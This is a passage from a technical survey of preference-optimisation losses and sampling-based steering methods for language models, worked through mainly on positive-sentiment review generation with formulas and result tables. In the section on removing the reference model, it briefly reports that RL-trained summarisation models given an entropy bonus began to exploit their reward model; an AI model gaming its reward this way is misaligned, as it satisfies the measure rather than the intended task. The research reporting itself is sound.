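| Positive sentiment | 10,000 | 100% |
| Low toxicity | 8,000 | 100% |
| Low toxicity | 9,000 | 100% |
| Low toxicity | 10,000 | 57% |

ODPO's lead over DPO in sentiment was clearest with 5,000 pairs. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, DPO barely reduced toxicity compared with the unsteered model, while ODPO cut it by almost half. ODPO's advantage on small datasets makes sense if the scores help the model tell informative pairs from near-ties, because a small dataset has fewer informative pairs.

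The shape of the offset also mattered. With 5,000 pairs, the logarithmic offset reached a positive-sentiment probability of about 0.8 at a drift of 0.4 nats. The offset that used the plain difference in scores reached that probability at about 1 nat, though it still beat DPO overall.

These counts do not show how far apart the two frontiers were. Sampling twice from one trained model also gives little evidence of how much results vary between training runs, and Amini and colleagues mention considerable variance at β below 1. ODPO also sets no limit on the gap, since its loss keeps falling as g grows. The models trained on 10,000 pairs wrote almost only positive reviews, but their drift was about ten times that of the models trained on 7,500.

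*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) also uses the size of the difference, but takes it from a reward model. For sentiment, the classifier already supplies the scores, so ODPO needs no extra training to get them.

### TDPO: controlling drift at each token

DPO's loss compares the probabilities of two whole texts and ignores how the model's other choices change along the way. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a review model with DPO and found that drift grew much faster along the rejected texts than along the preferred ones. They measured the drift along a text y by summing a KL divergence over its positions:

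D(y) = Σₜ KL(π_ref(·|x,y₍<t₎) ‖ π_θ(·|x,y₍<t₎))

Each term compares the two models' full distributions over the next token, given the tokens before position t. The divergence runs from the reference model to the policy, so it is large when the policy gives very low probability to tokens that are likely under the reference model.

Their method, TDPO, has two versions. The first subtracts the difference in drift from DPO's gap:

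L = −log σ(g − β[D(y_l) − D(y_w)])

The bracket comes from a token-by-token version of the shared objective. In this version, each unfinished response has its own normalising constant. The two responses go through different unfinished versions, so their constants no longer cancel as they do in DPO. Rewriting the constants in terms of the models' next-token distributions produces the two drift terms.

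A drawback of this version is that training can also lower the loss by increasing drift along the preferred text. The second version, TDPO₂, treats D(y_w) as a constant when computing the gradient and multiplies the bracket by a weight α. Training can then lower the loss through the bracket only by reducing drift along the rejected text.

Zeng and colleagues compared the methods on IMDb with GPT-2 Large. They used a RoBERTa sentiment classifier for the reward and measured reward and drift every 100 training steps. Both versions of TDPO achieved a better trade-off between reward and drift than DPO, and TDPO₂ achieved the best. Setting α to 1 or more made the reward hard to raise, so they used 0.5 in later experiments.

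However, the comparison tested DPO only at β = 0.1, but TDPO₂ at several values of α. Sweeping β, as the original DPO experiment did, might have narrowed the gap. The result is good evidence that TDPO₂ beats one common DPO setting, but weaker evidence that it beats DPO's best frontier.

### DiscoPOP: a loss found by automated search

Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, used GPT-4 to search for better losses. GPT-4 wrote a loss function as code, and an automatic test checked that it ran. The researchers then used it to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, scored the result on the chat benchmark MT-Bench and gave GPT-4 the score before its next attempt. After about 100 losses, they took the best ones and tested them on other tasks. They named the most consistent one DiscoPOP:

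L = (1 − s) log(1 + e⁻ᵍ) + s e⁻ᵍ, with s = σ(g/0.05)

The loss is the same as DPO's when the model clearly ranks a pair wrongly (s near 0), and it is e⁻ᵍ when the model clearly ranks the pair correctly (s near 1). In the search itself, DiscoPOP beat DPO by only 0.03 on MT-Bench's ten-point scale.

The blend creates a bump in the loss near a gap of zero, where training starts. Differentiating the formula shows that the loss rises with the gap at that point, so a very small step that lowers the loss makes the rejected text more likely. The loss has a local minimum at a gap of about −0.12. Training usually gets past the bump.

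For the sentiment test, Lu and colleagues started from a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on IMDb and trained it at β = 0.025, 0.05, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. They averaged reward and drift over ten sampling runs for each setting. At the three lowest values, DiscoPOP had higher reward and less drift than DPO. At 0.5 and 1 its reward was still generally higher, though both methods had lower rewards and more drift than at small β. A larger β should reduce drift, but it may have increased it here because β also scales the gradient.

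The same comparison included SLiC, an older method whose loss in this form is max(0, 1 − g). This loss is flat once the gap reaches 1, so it limits the gap much as IPO does. DiscoPOP's reward was only slightly higher than SLiC's at β = 0.05 and 0.1. Amini and colleagues also compared ODPO with SLiC and again found that ODPO did better.

DiscoPOP failed outside this range. At β = 0.01, the model wrote mostly negative reviews, with a mean reward of about 0.15. Lu and colleagues suspect that training got stuck in the local minimum. The arithmetic supports this explanation, since a gap of −0.12 at that β means a log-ratio gap of −12 nats, which is a strong preference for the rejected text. At β = 2.5 and above, the loss spiked and training collapsed. The search had used only β = 0.05, so it could not rule out losses that fail at other settings.

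### KTO: one label per text

*KTO* (2024) introduced Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, which learns from single texts marked good or bad. The name comes from the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. With r̂ for the implicit reward, the loss on a text is

L = λ_D σ(z₀ − r̂) if the text is good, and L = λ_U σ(r̂ − z₀) if it is bad

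The reference point z₀ is β times the policy's current drift from the reference model. Training raises the implicit reward of good texts above this point and lowers that of bad texts below it. *SLIME* (2026) explains that the weights λ_D and λ_U can compensate when one kind of text is much rarer than the other.

KTO suits sentiment data because a classifier can label each review positive or negative without comparing it to another. But a yes-or-no label discards even more of the score than a ranking does. Two positive reviews scored 0.6 and 0.99 get the same label, while a preference pair would at least record which scored higher.

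### SimPO and ORPO: no reference model

DPO needs the reference model's probabilities for every text in the training data. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, replace the implicit reward with the average log-probability per token under the policy alone:

L = −log σ((β/|y_w|) log π_θ(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π_θ(y_l|x) − γ)

Here |y| is the number of tokens and γ is a fixed margin by which the preferred text's reward should exceed the other's. β only scales the reward and does not penalise drift. SimPO cut training time by about 20% and peak memory by about 10% compared with a standard DPO implementation. Computing the reference probabilities separately would remove DPO's memory disadvantage.

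A second purpose of SimPO's change was to train average log-probability directly, since this is close to what determines which text the model writes. After DPO training, the preferred text had the higher average in only about half of the training pairs. Dividing by length is essential. Without it, one model's win rate on a chat benchmark fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, and its answers became long and repetitive.

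*ORPO* (2024) removes the reference model in another way, by adding a preference term to ordinary supervised training:

L = −log p(y_w|x) − λ log σ(log odds(y_w|x) − log odds(y_l|x))

In this loss, p is the exponential of the average log-probability per token, and the odds are p/(1 − p). The first term trains the model to write the preferred text, and the second raises the odds of that text relative to the rejected one. *ORPO* argues for odds because a ratio of plain probabilities would suppress the rejected text too strongly while the model is still learning the task. *RainbowPO* (2024) notes that averaging over tokens also gives ORPO a form of length control, as in SimPO.

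Meng and colleagues compared these losses on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo judges each model's answers against its own. They tuned every method and corrected the win rates for length:

| Loss | Mistral-7B, base | Mistral-7B, instruct | Llama-3-8B, base | Llama-3-8B, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% | 18.2% | 40.3% |
| IPO | 11.8% | 20.3% | 14.4% | 35.6% |
| KTO | 13.1% | 24.5% | 14.2% | 33.1% |
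| ORPO | 14.7% | 24.5% | 12.2% | 28.5% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% | 22.0% | 44.7% |

Only SimPO beat DPO here. *SLIME* describes KTO as matching or exceeding DPO, so KTO's results depend on the test. None of the papers introducing IPO, KTO, SimPO and ORPO published a sentiment frontier. Chat win rates are a poor substitute because they mix many qualities and do not compare the methods at equal drift.

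### What disappears with the reference model

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, show what SimPO optimises instead. Leaving aside the length correction and the margin, which do not follow from the derivation, it solves

maximise E[r(x,y)] + β × H(π)

where H is the policy's entropy. The optimum is π*(y|x) = exp(r(x,y)/β)/Z(x). This is the target distribution with π_ref taken out, as if the reference model had given every text the same probability.

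In the running example at β = 0.5, "a delight" would get a probability of 0.67 instead of 0.34, and the drift would be about 1.0 nats instead of 0.30. The consequences are worse over all possible texts, because any two texts with the same score get the same probability, even if one is a fluent review and the other is a jumble of cheerful words. A sentiment classifier does not measure fluency, so the optimum itself does not protect against nonsense.

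Meng and colleagues found that models trained with SimPO drifted fairly little from their starting point, as measured on held-out preferred responses. They attribute this to low learning rates, varied data and large models' tendency to retain what they have learned. They accept that a model could in principle reach a low SimPO loss while its text degenerates.

Çağatan and Akgün add that DPO's reference term may matter less than it seems to. When they trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO, the reference model's log-probability difference between the two texts stayed within a narrow range. A constant such as γ can therefore roughly replace it. Raheja and Pochhi accordingly list the target margin as SimPO's form of regularisation, though a margin between two texts does not limit how far the probability of either text moves from its value under the reference model.

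Fixed data no longer protects a model once it trains on its own new samples. Çağatan and Akgün tested this on Reddit summaries with Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus instead of a KL penalty. At a learning rate where the KL penalty worked well, every model trained with the bonus began to exploit the reward model. The 2.8-billion-parameter model did so even at much lower rates and never beat its starting point. A KL penalty grows as the policy drifts and pulls it back, whereas an entropy bonus grows as the policy's own texts become less likely. Each setting was run only once, and the task was not sentiment, but the difference in stability was large.

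For sentiment, omitting the reference model may not save enough to justify this risk. The reference model in these tests is small, and it is needed anyway to evaluate drift. DPO's own guarantee is also weaker than it looks, because it holds only at the optimum, and using fixed labels has already shifted that optimum.

### What the sentiment results show together

ODPO, TDPO and DiscoPOP each produced a better sentiment frontier than DPO in the papers that introduced them. These experiments don't support a ranking of the three losses, because they used different data and different ranges of β, and none compared the three directly. The case for ODPO is strongest, because it was tested over the same wide range of β as DPO and it uses scores that DPO discards, which readily explains its advantage. ODPO also suits cases where a classifier is already available and preference pairs are few.

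The results provide less evidence about whether the unlimited gap does harm in practice. ODPO and DiscoPOP improved on DPO without limiting the gap, and SLiC, which does limit it, did not outperform them. Stopping training early may avoid most of the damage on IMDb. An IPO frontier with the same model, pairs and classifier would test this directly.

Other methods that never train a reward model can therefore outperform plain DPO. A sampling method that produces more positive sentiment than DPO at the same drift from the original model does not necessarily outperform fine-tuning in general, particularly if it uses the classifier's scores. ODPO also uses those scores, so it would be the fairer comparison.

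## The case for sampling: controlling a model without changing its weights

ODPO uses the classifier's scores to train the model's weights. Supporters of sampling-based control see little need for this training, because the frozen reference model and the classifier together already define the target distribution, and texts only need to be drawn from it. Weng and colleagues describe this as probabilistic reasoning, in which one samples what the language model would write given that the finished text has the attribute.

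Sampling is attractive in practice because control stays adjustable after training. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) note in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* that a fine-tuned model is efficient to run but offers little control over the reward afterwards. With a frozen model, β can change from one request to the next. The same weights can produce a mildly warm review, a glowing one with a different β, or a hostile one with a different classifier.

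Yang and Klein (2021) add in *FUDGE* that it is hard to separate the attribute from everything else that fine-tuning texts have in common. A model trained on positive film reviews might also pick up their usual length or favourite genres. This objection is stronger against ordinary supervised training than against DPO on IMDb, where the frozen model wrote both texts in every pair.

### Best-of-N

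Best-of-N needs only the frozen model, which writes N complete reviews, and the classifier, which picks the best one. In the running example with N = 4, "long" is picked only if all four draws are "long", which has probability 0.6⁴ = 0.13. "A delight" is picked if at least one of the four draws is "a delight", which has probability 1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.34.

| Continuation | Reference probability | Target at β = 0.5 | Best-of-4 | Soft best-of-4 at β = 0.5 |
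|---|---|---|---|---|
| "long" | 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| "watchable" | 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| "a delight" | 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.22 |

Best-of-4 has a mean reward of 0.61 at a drift of 0.52 nats. No distribution over these three texts could exceed 0.63 at that drift, so this simple procedure is close to optimal.

Many papers calculate the drift as log N − (N − 1)/N, which gives 0.64 nats for N = 4. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this is only an upper bound. In the example, the true drift is lower because the four draws can include the same text more than once, which rarely happens with long responses. Beirami and colleagues also show that best-of-N beats a fresh sample from the reference model at most N/(N + 1) of the time, or 80% for N = 4.

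Under the bound, the number of samples that best-of-N needs grows by a factor of about 2.7 with each further nat of drift. The DPO review model that Amini and colleagues measured had drifted 6.76 nats, and best-of-N would need at least 2,300 samples per review to move that far.

Like IPO, best-of-N uses only the ranking of the scores, not how much they differ. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) shows that, when rewards have no ties, best-of-N multiplies a text's reference probability by N × F^(N−1), where F is the share of the reference model's texts that score no higher. The target multiplies it by exp(r/β)/Z. These factors are equal only if the reward is a constant plus β(N − 1) log F, and there is no reason to expect an ordinary sentiment classifier's scores to have that form.

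*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) shows that, under simplifying assumptions, best-of-N approaches the optimal solution for its level of drift as texts get longer, provided N grows exponentially with length.

Soft best-of-N also draws N texts, but it takes the size of their scores into account by picking one at random with probability proportional to exp(r/β). As N grows, its output approaches the target distribution, whereas plain best-of-N gets closer to always writing "a delight". With four samples, soft best-of-N is still some way from the target, as the last column of the table shows. According to *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), plain best-of-N has no general guarantee of approximating the target at a fixed N, while the soft version can come close if β is large enough. When β is small, the target depends on texts that N draws are likely to miss.

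### Reweighting each token

Best-of-N uses most of its computation to generate complete texts that it then discards. The alternative is to steer the model during generation, which requires a prefix scorer, a function that predicts the finished text's score from an unfinished text.

Yang and Klein's method, FUDGE, trains a prefix scorer from labelled texts. If a finished review is positive, then every prefix of it ("The", "The film", "The film was" and so on) becomes a training example with the label "positive". The classifier therefore learns to predict how the review will end, even when nothing positive has appeared yet. At each step of writing, FUDGE then does the following:

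1. The frozen model gives a probability for every possible next token.
2. The prefix scorer estimates, for each of the 200 likeliest tokens, the probability that the finished review will be positive if that token comes next.
3. FUDGE multiplies the two numbers for each token, rescales the products to add up to one, and samples a token.

This is Bayes' rule applied one token at a time. Suppose the rewards in the running example are the classifier's probabilities of "positive". The products are 0.6 × 0 = 0 for "long", 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 for "watchable" and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for "a". After normalising, the next token is "watchable" with probability 0.6 and "a" with probability 0.4. With a perfect prefix scorer and no 200-token limit, the finished texts would exactly follow the target distribution whose reward is the logarithm of the classifier's probability, at β = 1.

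Yang and Klein tested whether separate scorers can be combined by having GPT-2 Medium complete couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets. The second line had to fit the metre, rhyme with the first and end a sentence. FUDGE used one scorer for each requirement and added their log-probabilities. It met all three requirements for 44% of the 154 opening lines, compared with 21% for a model fine-tuned on all three together and none for the unsteered model. Its perplexity was higher than the fine-tuned model's (70.9 against 55.8). This is good evidence that FUDGE can combine attributes without joint training, though the fine-tuned model was trained with ordinary supervised learning rather than a preference method.

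Controlled decoding, from Mudgal and colleagues, applies the same idea to any reward. For a next token z, given the text so far, it samples from

π(z) ∝ π_ref(z) × exp(λV(z))

Here V(z) is the expected reward of the finished text if z comes next and the frozen model writes the rest. The strength λ corresponds to 1/β, and the user can change it at any time without retraining V.

There are two ways to train V, CD-FUDGE and CD-Q. CD-FUDGE has the frozen model write complete responses, scores them, and trains V at every prefix to predict the final reward. The reward for a single response is a noisy estimate of a prefix's value, since a promising opening can still end badly, but the errors average out over many responses. CD-Q uses the fact that the value of a prefix equals the average value of its one-token extensions, weighted by the frozen model's probabilities. It trains V at each prefix to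 match that average, and uses the real reward only at the end of the text. CD-Q can therefore learn from stored responses from any source, but it needs the frozen model's next-token probabilities during training. In the test that rewarded longer responses, Mudgal and colleagues found CD-FUDGE's predictions much noisier than CD-Q's.

Zhao and colleagues point out that even with a perfect V, controlled decoding does not produce the shared target distribution. Suppose the frozen model can also write "surprisingly" after "The film was", and then writes "good" (reward 1) half the time and "dull" (reward 0) the other half. The expected reward is 0.5, the same as for "watchable", so controlled decoding multiplies both probabilities by the same factor. But the target weights a prefix by the average of exp(r/β). At β = 0.5, that average is (7.39 + 1)/2 = 4.19 for "surprisingly" and 2.72 for "watchable".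 At β = 0.1, it is 74 times as large for "surprisingly". The target gives "surprisingly" more weight because steering can continue at the next token and make "good" more likely, whereas V is calculated as if steering stops. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that their objective, which penalises drift one token at a time, is more restrictive than the one behind RLHF and DPO.

Because of the same gap, Yang and Klein chose not to strengthen FUDGE by multiplying the scorer's output by a constant. They note that this departs from Bayes' rule. The strength is easy to adjust, but the adjusted method no longer samples from the target distribution for the new strength.

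Mudgal and colleagues also use V to choose between longer pieces of text. Their blockwise variant draws K continuations of M tokens each from the frozen model, keeps the one with the highest V, and repeats from there. For a positive review, it might compare four versions of the first sentence, then four versions of the second. The drift is at most log K − (K − 1)/K per block, so the drift for a review of four blocks with K = 4 is at most about 2.5 nats. In their tests, this variant matched best-of-N on some rewards with far fewer samples. It can show the reader each block as soon as it is chosen, while best-of-N must finish every candidate first.

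### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

In all of these token-by-token methods, an error in the prefix scorer passes uncorrected into the finished text. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which Zhao and colleagues adapted to language models, can correct such errors. It generates several texts in parallel and uses a prefix scorer, called a twist function and written ψ, to decide which ones to continue. The ideal twist function is the average of exp(r/β) over the frozen model's possible completions of the text.

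In its simplest form, writing a positive review takes five steps:

1. Start K copies of the prompt, and let the frozen model add one token to each.
2. Give each partial text a weight of ψ(now)/ψ(before), which measures how much the new token improved its prospects.
3. Draw K partial texts from this set, with replacement and with probability proportional to weight. Promising texts tend to be cloned and poor ones dropped.
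4. Repeat until the texts are complete. At the last token, use the real exp(r/β) from the classifier in place of ψ(now).
5. Pick one finished text with probability proportional to its final weight.

Suppose K = 4 and β = 0.5, and the first tokens are "long", "long", "watchable" and "surprisingly". If ψ is 1 for the bare prompt, the weights are 1, 1, 2.72 and 4.19. On average, "surprisingly" gets 1.9 copies in the next round and each "long" gets 0.45. If one copy then becomes "surprisingly good" and another "surprisingly dull", their final weights are 7.39/4.19 = 1.76 and 1/4.19 = 0.24.

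The weights along a text multiply to exp(r/β) whatever the twist function is, because each ψ appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. If the twist function had rated "surprisingly" twice as highly, at 8.39, about twice as many copies would have survived relative to the others, but the final weight of "surprisingly good" would have been 0.88 instead of 1.76. These two effects cancel on average. For this reason, Zhao and colleagues show that the method's estimate of Z is correct on average for any twist function, and that its samples approach the target as K grows.

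The correction is limited when K is small, because a dropped text cannot return and, after several rounds of cloning, all K texts may share the same opening. A poor twist function therefore makes any one run less accurate, and compensating for it requires more parallel texts.

Zhao and colleagues reduce the computation required by also using ψ to choose tokens, sampling each one from π_ref(z) × ψ(z) rather than from the frozen model alone. The weights then account for the changed probabilities. They train the twist function with a contrastive method, which raises ψ on prefixes of texts that represent the target and lowers it on prefixes that the current twist function already favours. When exact samples from the target are unavailable, they use the best available samples and weight them by their true final scores.

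Without the cloning and dropping, the procedure becomes importance sampling, which generates K complete texts and picks one at random with probability proportional to its weight. If every token is sampled from the frozen model, this is soft best-of-N.

### Revising whole texts

Classifiers work best on finished texts, and a third approach never has to score an unfinished one. It starts with a complete text and revises it repeatedly. Each text has an energy,

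U(y) = −log π_ref(y|x) − r(x,y)/β

which is low when the text is both likely under the frozen model and positive. The target distribution is then exp(−U) divided by Z, so sampling from the target means visiting each text in proportion to exp(−U).

*Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models* (Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov, 2022) introduced an influential version called MuCoLa. It represents each token by its embedding, the list of numbers the model uses to encode it. To write a 20-token review, MuCoLa starts with 20 random embeddings. It calculates the small change to them that would lower the energy most, makes that change with random noise added, and moves each result to the nearest real token. It repeats this up to 250 times, with progressively less noise. All positions change together, so the end of a review can influence its beginning.

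MuCoLa replaces the fixed weight 1/β with a threshold, such as a probability above 0.9 that the text is positive. A penalty grows while the text misses the threshold and fades once the text meets it. Kumar and colleagues argue that the energy then reduces to −log π_ref, so the result is a true sample from the language model that also satisfies the constraint.

Du, Amini and colleagues (2023), in *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation*, show that a method that uses only the slope of the energy at each real token lacks the information to sample each text at the right frequency, because those slopes do not determine how the energies of different tokens compare. They checked this on a toy language with two tokens, where they could calculate the exact distributions. MuCoLa's samples came close to the target distribution for some step sizes but never matched it,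 while those from an earlier method, COLD, were far from it.

The standard remedy is the Metropolis–Hastings rule, which proposes a revision and accepts or rejects it. If a revision and its reverse are equally likely to be proposed, the rule accepts a change from y to y′ with probability π*(y′)/π*(y), or always if that ratio exceeds 1. Z cancels in this ratio, as it does in DPO. At β = 0.5, a proposal to change "a delight" to "long" would be accepted 81% of the time. Du and colleagues built samplers on this rule and found that these samplers generally produced more fluent text with better control than the methods that miss their target.

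Pynadath and Zhang (2025), in *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing*, instead move further from exact sampling. In their method, DAB, the language model first writes a continuation. DAB then uses the classifier's gradient to draw a guide word for every position. The guide words may be positive together without forming a sentence, so the language model rewrites the continuation from left to right, with a penalty on tokens whose embeddings are far from the guide word at that position. DAB repeats the last two steps and returns the continuation with the best classifier score.

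Pynadath and Zhang tested positive continuations of 12, 20 and 50 tokens. They compared DAB with MuCoLa, COLD, BOLT (which adds adjustable biases to the model's token scores) and LM-Steer (which learns a change to the model's word embeddings from training data). One classifier guided the sampling methods, and two others, trained on Yelp reviews and on the SST-2 set of film-review sentences, checked the results:

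| Method | Guiding classifier | Yelp classifier | SST-2 classifier | Grammaticality | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuCoLa | 0.841 | 0.843 | 0.899 | 0.681 | 34.8 |
| COLD | 0.697 | 0.515 | 0.670 | 0.731 | 15.9 |
| BOLT | 0.903 | 0.747 | 0.878 | 0.874 | 9.9 |
| LM-Steer | – | 0.900 | 0.948 | 0.564 | 72.2 |
| DAB | 0.992 | 0.894 | 0.975 | 0.860 | 11.8 |

The first three score columns give the average probability of positive sentiment. DAB had by far the best combination of sentiment and fluency. Its score fell by about 0.1 on the Yelp classifier and BOLT's fell by about 0.16, while MuCoLa's did not fall. This suggests some of the apparent gain from DAB and BOLT was specific to the classifier that guided them, though both still scored well on SST-2. The test did not include a preference-trained model or measure drift, so it shows progress among revision methods rather than an advantage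 over DPO.

### TRACE: an exact look-ahead through a simpler model

The sum over all possible endings is intractable because a language model's next token can depend on everything before it. TRACE, by Weng and colleagues, computes the sum on a simpler copy of the model, a hidden Markov model that moves between a fixed number of hidden states. Each token depends only on the current state, and each state depends only on the previous one. Weng and colleagues fit the hidden Markov model once to a large sample of the language model's text, then reuse it for every attribute.

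The classifier must be simple too. It gives each word in the vocabulary a weight between 0 and 1, then multiplies the weights of a text's words to get the probability that the text has the attribute. Weng and colleagues fit the weights to the scores of a stronger classifier. They tested TRACE on toxicity, fictional characters and political text, but the same calculation would apply to positive reviews.

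Suppose there are two hidden states, praise and complaint, and the state stays the same from one token to the next with probability 0.8. The words produced in the praise state have an average weight of 0.92, and those in the complaint state 0.36. TRACE works backwards from the end of the review:

- With no tokens left, the expected product of the remaining weights is 1 in both states.
- With one token left, it is 0.8 × 0.92 + 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.81 from praise, and 0.2 × 0.92 + 0.8 × 0.36 = 0.47 from complaint.
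- With two tokens left, it is 0.8 × 0.92 × 0.81 + 0.2 × 0.36 × 0.47 = 0.63 from praise, and by the same rule 0.28 from complaint.

With GPT-2's vocabulary, these few multiplications cover all 2.5 billion two-token endings. TRACE can do them before writing begins because they don't depend on the prompt. During writing, it only has to track the probability of each state. If "surprisingly" implies a 90% chance of praise and "long" a 30% chance, their look-ahead values are 0.59 and 0.39. TRACE multiplies the frozen model's probability for each token by that token's look-ahead value and by the weights of the words so far, then samples as FUDGE does.

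The calculation is exact for the hidden Markov model, but that model is only a rough copy of the language model. Weng and colleagues found that a copy fitted to 10 million samples controlled toxicity better than one fitted to 1 million. The word weights are also an approximation, since "Not good, just bad" and "not bad, just good" contain the same words and so get the same score. Weng and colleagues confirm that word weights cannot fully capture attributes such as toxicity, but argue that an exact look-ahead with a simple classifier can still beat an inexact one with a better classifier. This is plausible for toxicity, where much of the evidence is in single words. Sentiment depends more on negation and contrast, so the method may work less well for it.

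### Searching for a text or sampling from the target

All these methods leave the weights alone, but some of them look for a single high-scoring text while others try to reproduce the target distribution. The difference becomes clear when they get more computation:

| Method | Effect of more samples or steps |
|---|---|
| Best-of-N | Approaches the highest-scoring text the model can write |
| DAB | Finds revisions with higher classifier scores |
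| Soft best-of-N and twisted sequential Monte Carlo | Approach the target distribution |
| Revision with the Metropolis–Hastings rule | Approaches the target distribution |
| MuCoLa | Approaches a distribution other than the target |
| FUDGE, tokenwise controlled decoding and TRACE | None, since they write one text in a single pass and depend on the prefix scorer |

The same prefix scorer can serve either purpose. Zhao and colleagues note that always choosing the token with the highest ideal twist value does not produce samples from the target. In the running example, this rule would produce "a delight" every time.

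Search is a reasonable choice for someone who wants one very positive review. But it shares the weakness that Korbak and colleagues identified in plain reward maximisation, because only the limited number of attempts stops it from concentrating on whatever the classifier rates highest. In best-of-N, N therefore determines both how much computation is used and how far the output can drift from the original model. Sampling separates these choices, since β sets how strongly to steer and the amount of computation affects only how accurately this is done.

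### Rare attributes and unreliable scorers

Twisted sequential Monte Carlo corrects for errors in the twist function but not for errors in the classifier. A more accurate sampler therefore reproduces the classifier's mistakes more faithfully. DPO has the same problem when the classifier labels its preference pairs.

Methods without a final correction also suffer from errors in the prefix scorer. Mudgal and colleagues tested two prefix scorers on pairs of finished replies. On test data, both scorers identified the reply people had preferred as more helpful and harmless 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model used to train them. Their predictions from the first few words are probably worse, because finished replies are easier to judge. Yang and Klein accept that FUDGE cannot guarantee the attribute, both because its scorer is approximate and because it considers only 200 tokens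 at each step.

Rare attributes make prefix scorers harder to train, because few examples have the attribute. They also make sampling harder, because it can only select from what the frozen model produces. In *Improving Constrained Generation in Language Models via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Kim, Nam and Lee (2025) measured how severe this problem can be. They used a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, and chose toxicity as the attribute because the model hardly ever produces it. The reward r was the logarithm of a classifier's toxicity probability. They drew exact samples from the target by rejection, generating stories from the frozen model and accepting each one with probability exp(r/β).

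| Setting | Stories accepted | Mean toxicity of accepted stories |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 100% | 0.010 |
| β = 1 | 0.99% | 0.378 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.06% | 0.913 |

At β = 0.1, the frozen model has to generate roughly 1,700 stories for each one accepted. A hundred parallel texts would usually contain none that represent the target, so a twist function would have almost nothing to learn from.

Kim, Nam and Lee respond by changing the model's weights after all. They train a twist function in the usual way, generate stories with twisted sequential Monte Carlo, and fine-tune the language model on those stories. The new model produces the attribute more often, so a new twist function is easier to train. They then repeat the cycle.

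Without a correction, each round of fine-tuning would move the target along with the model. The correction is to multiply exp(r/β) by the original model's probability for a text divided by the new model's. If fine-tuning raised the probability of "a delight" from 0.1 to 0.5, for example, its weight would be multiplied by 0.2. The original model and the classifier therefore still define the target, and only the starting point for sampling moves closer to it.

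After two rounds, the method's stories were closer to the target in toxicity and variety than those of models fine-tuned directly with DPO or GRPO, and it needed fewer parallel texts to achieve this. But the KL divergence from the target to the distribution that proposes tokens fell only from 7.971 to 7.030 nats in the first round, and to 7.016 in the second. The experiment used one very small model, one prompt and a deliberately simple twist network, so it does not show whether a stronger twist function would have made the fine-tuning unnecessary.

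The method also loses some of sampling's flexibility. Fine-tuning ties the new model to one attribute and one value of β, so a different request could need another round of training. The weights in the final step still allow some adjustment, but they work well only for targets close to the one used in training.

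## The case for combining them: preference training that guides a frozen model

Kim, Nam and Lee fine-tuned the model that writes the text, which tied it to one attribute. The alternative is to train a separate small model to guide a large one whose weights stay fixed. This could combine DPO's simple training, at a small model's scale, with much of sampling's flexibility. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Weak-to-Strong Search* that learning a prefix scorer from scratch can be as difficult as fine-tuning a large model. Their guide needs no such scorer, and it can steer any number of large models without retraining.

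### A prefix scorer made from two small models

The guide consists of two versions of a small model, one from before DPO and one from after. The score of a text is the log-ratio of the probabilities they give it:

score(y) = log(π_tuned(y|x)/π_untuned(y|x))

For a finished text, the log-ratio between the tuned and untuned small models is DPO's implicit reward divided by β. The same formula can score an unfinished text. Under the target distribution, the probability of a prefix is its reference probability times ψ/Z, where ψ is the ideal twist function from sequential Monte Carlo, here for the untuned small model. If DPO reached its target exactly, the log-ratio would therefore be log ψ − log Z. Since log Z is the same for every response to the prompt, the two small models would then score prefixes perfectly for their own completions.

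Suppose the text so far is "The film was", and DPO has taught the small model to write positive reviews:

| Next token | Small model, untuned | Small model, tuned | Log-ratio | Large model, frozen | Large model × small models' ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "long" | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.69 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| "watchable" | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| "surprisingly" | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

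DPO doubled the small model's probability for "surprisingly", so the token's score is log 2 = 0.69. A text's score is the sum of its token scores. If DPO also raised the probability of "good" after "surprisingly" from 0.5 to 0.9 and lowered that of "dull" from 0.5 to 0.1, then "surprisingly good" scores 0.69 + 0.59 = 1.28 and "surprisingly dull" scores 0.69 − 1.61 = −0.92.

The last column shows emulated fine-tuning, which multiplies the large model's probability for each token by the ratio of the small models' probabilities. Raising the ratio to a power above 1 strengthens the steering. All three models must share a vocabulary. A search avoids that restriction by having the large model write several candidates and keeping those with the highest log-ratio. It needs only the candidates' text from the large model, so it also works with a commercial model whose probabilities are hidden.

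### Weak-to-strong search

Zhou and colleagues search in chunks of a few tokens. In their standard setting, the search keeps four unfinished reviews at a time:

1. The large model writes four different five-token continuations of each review, which gives 16 candidates.
2. The small models score all 16, and the four with the highest log-ratios survive.
3. The cycle repeats until the reviews are complete, and the search returns the one with the highest score.

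If this method keeps only one text after each chunk, it is the blockwise version of controlled decoding with a different scorer. If the chunk is also as long as the whole review, the method is best-of-N.

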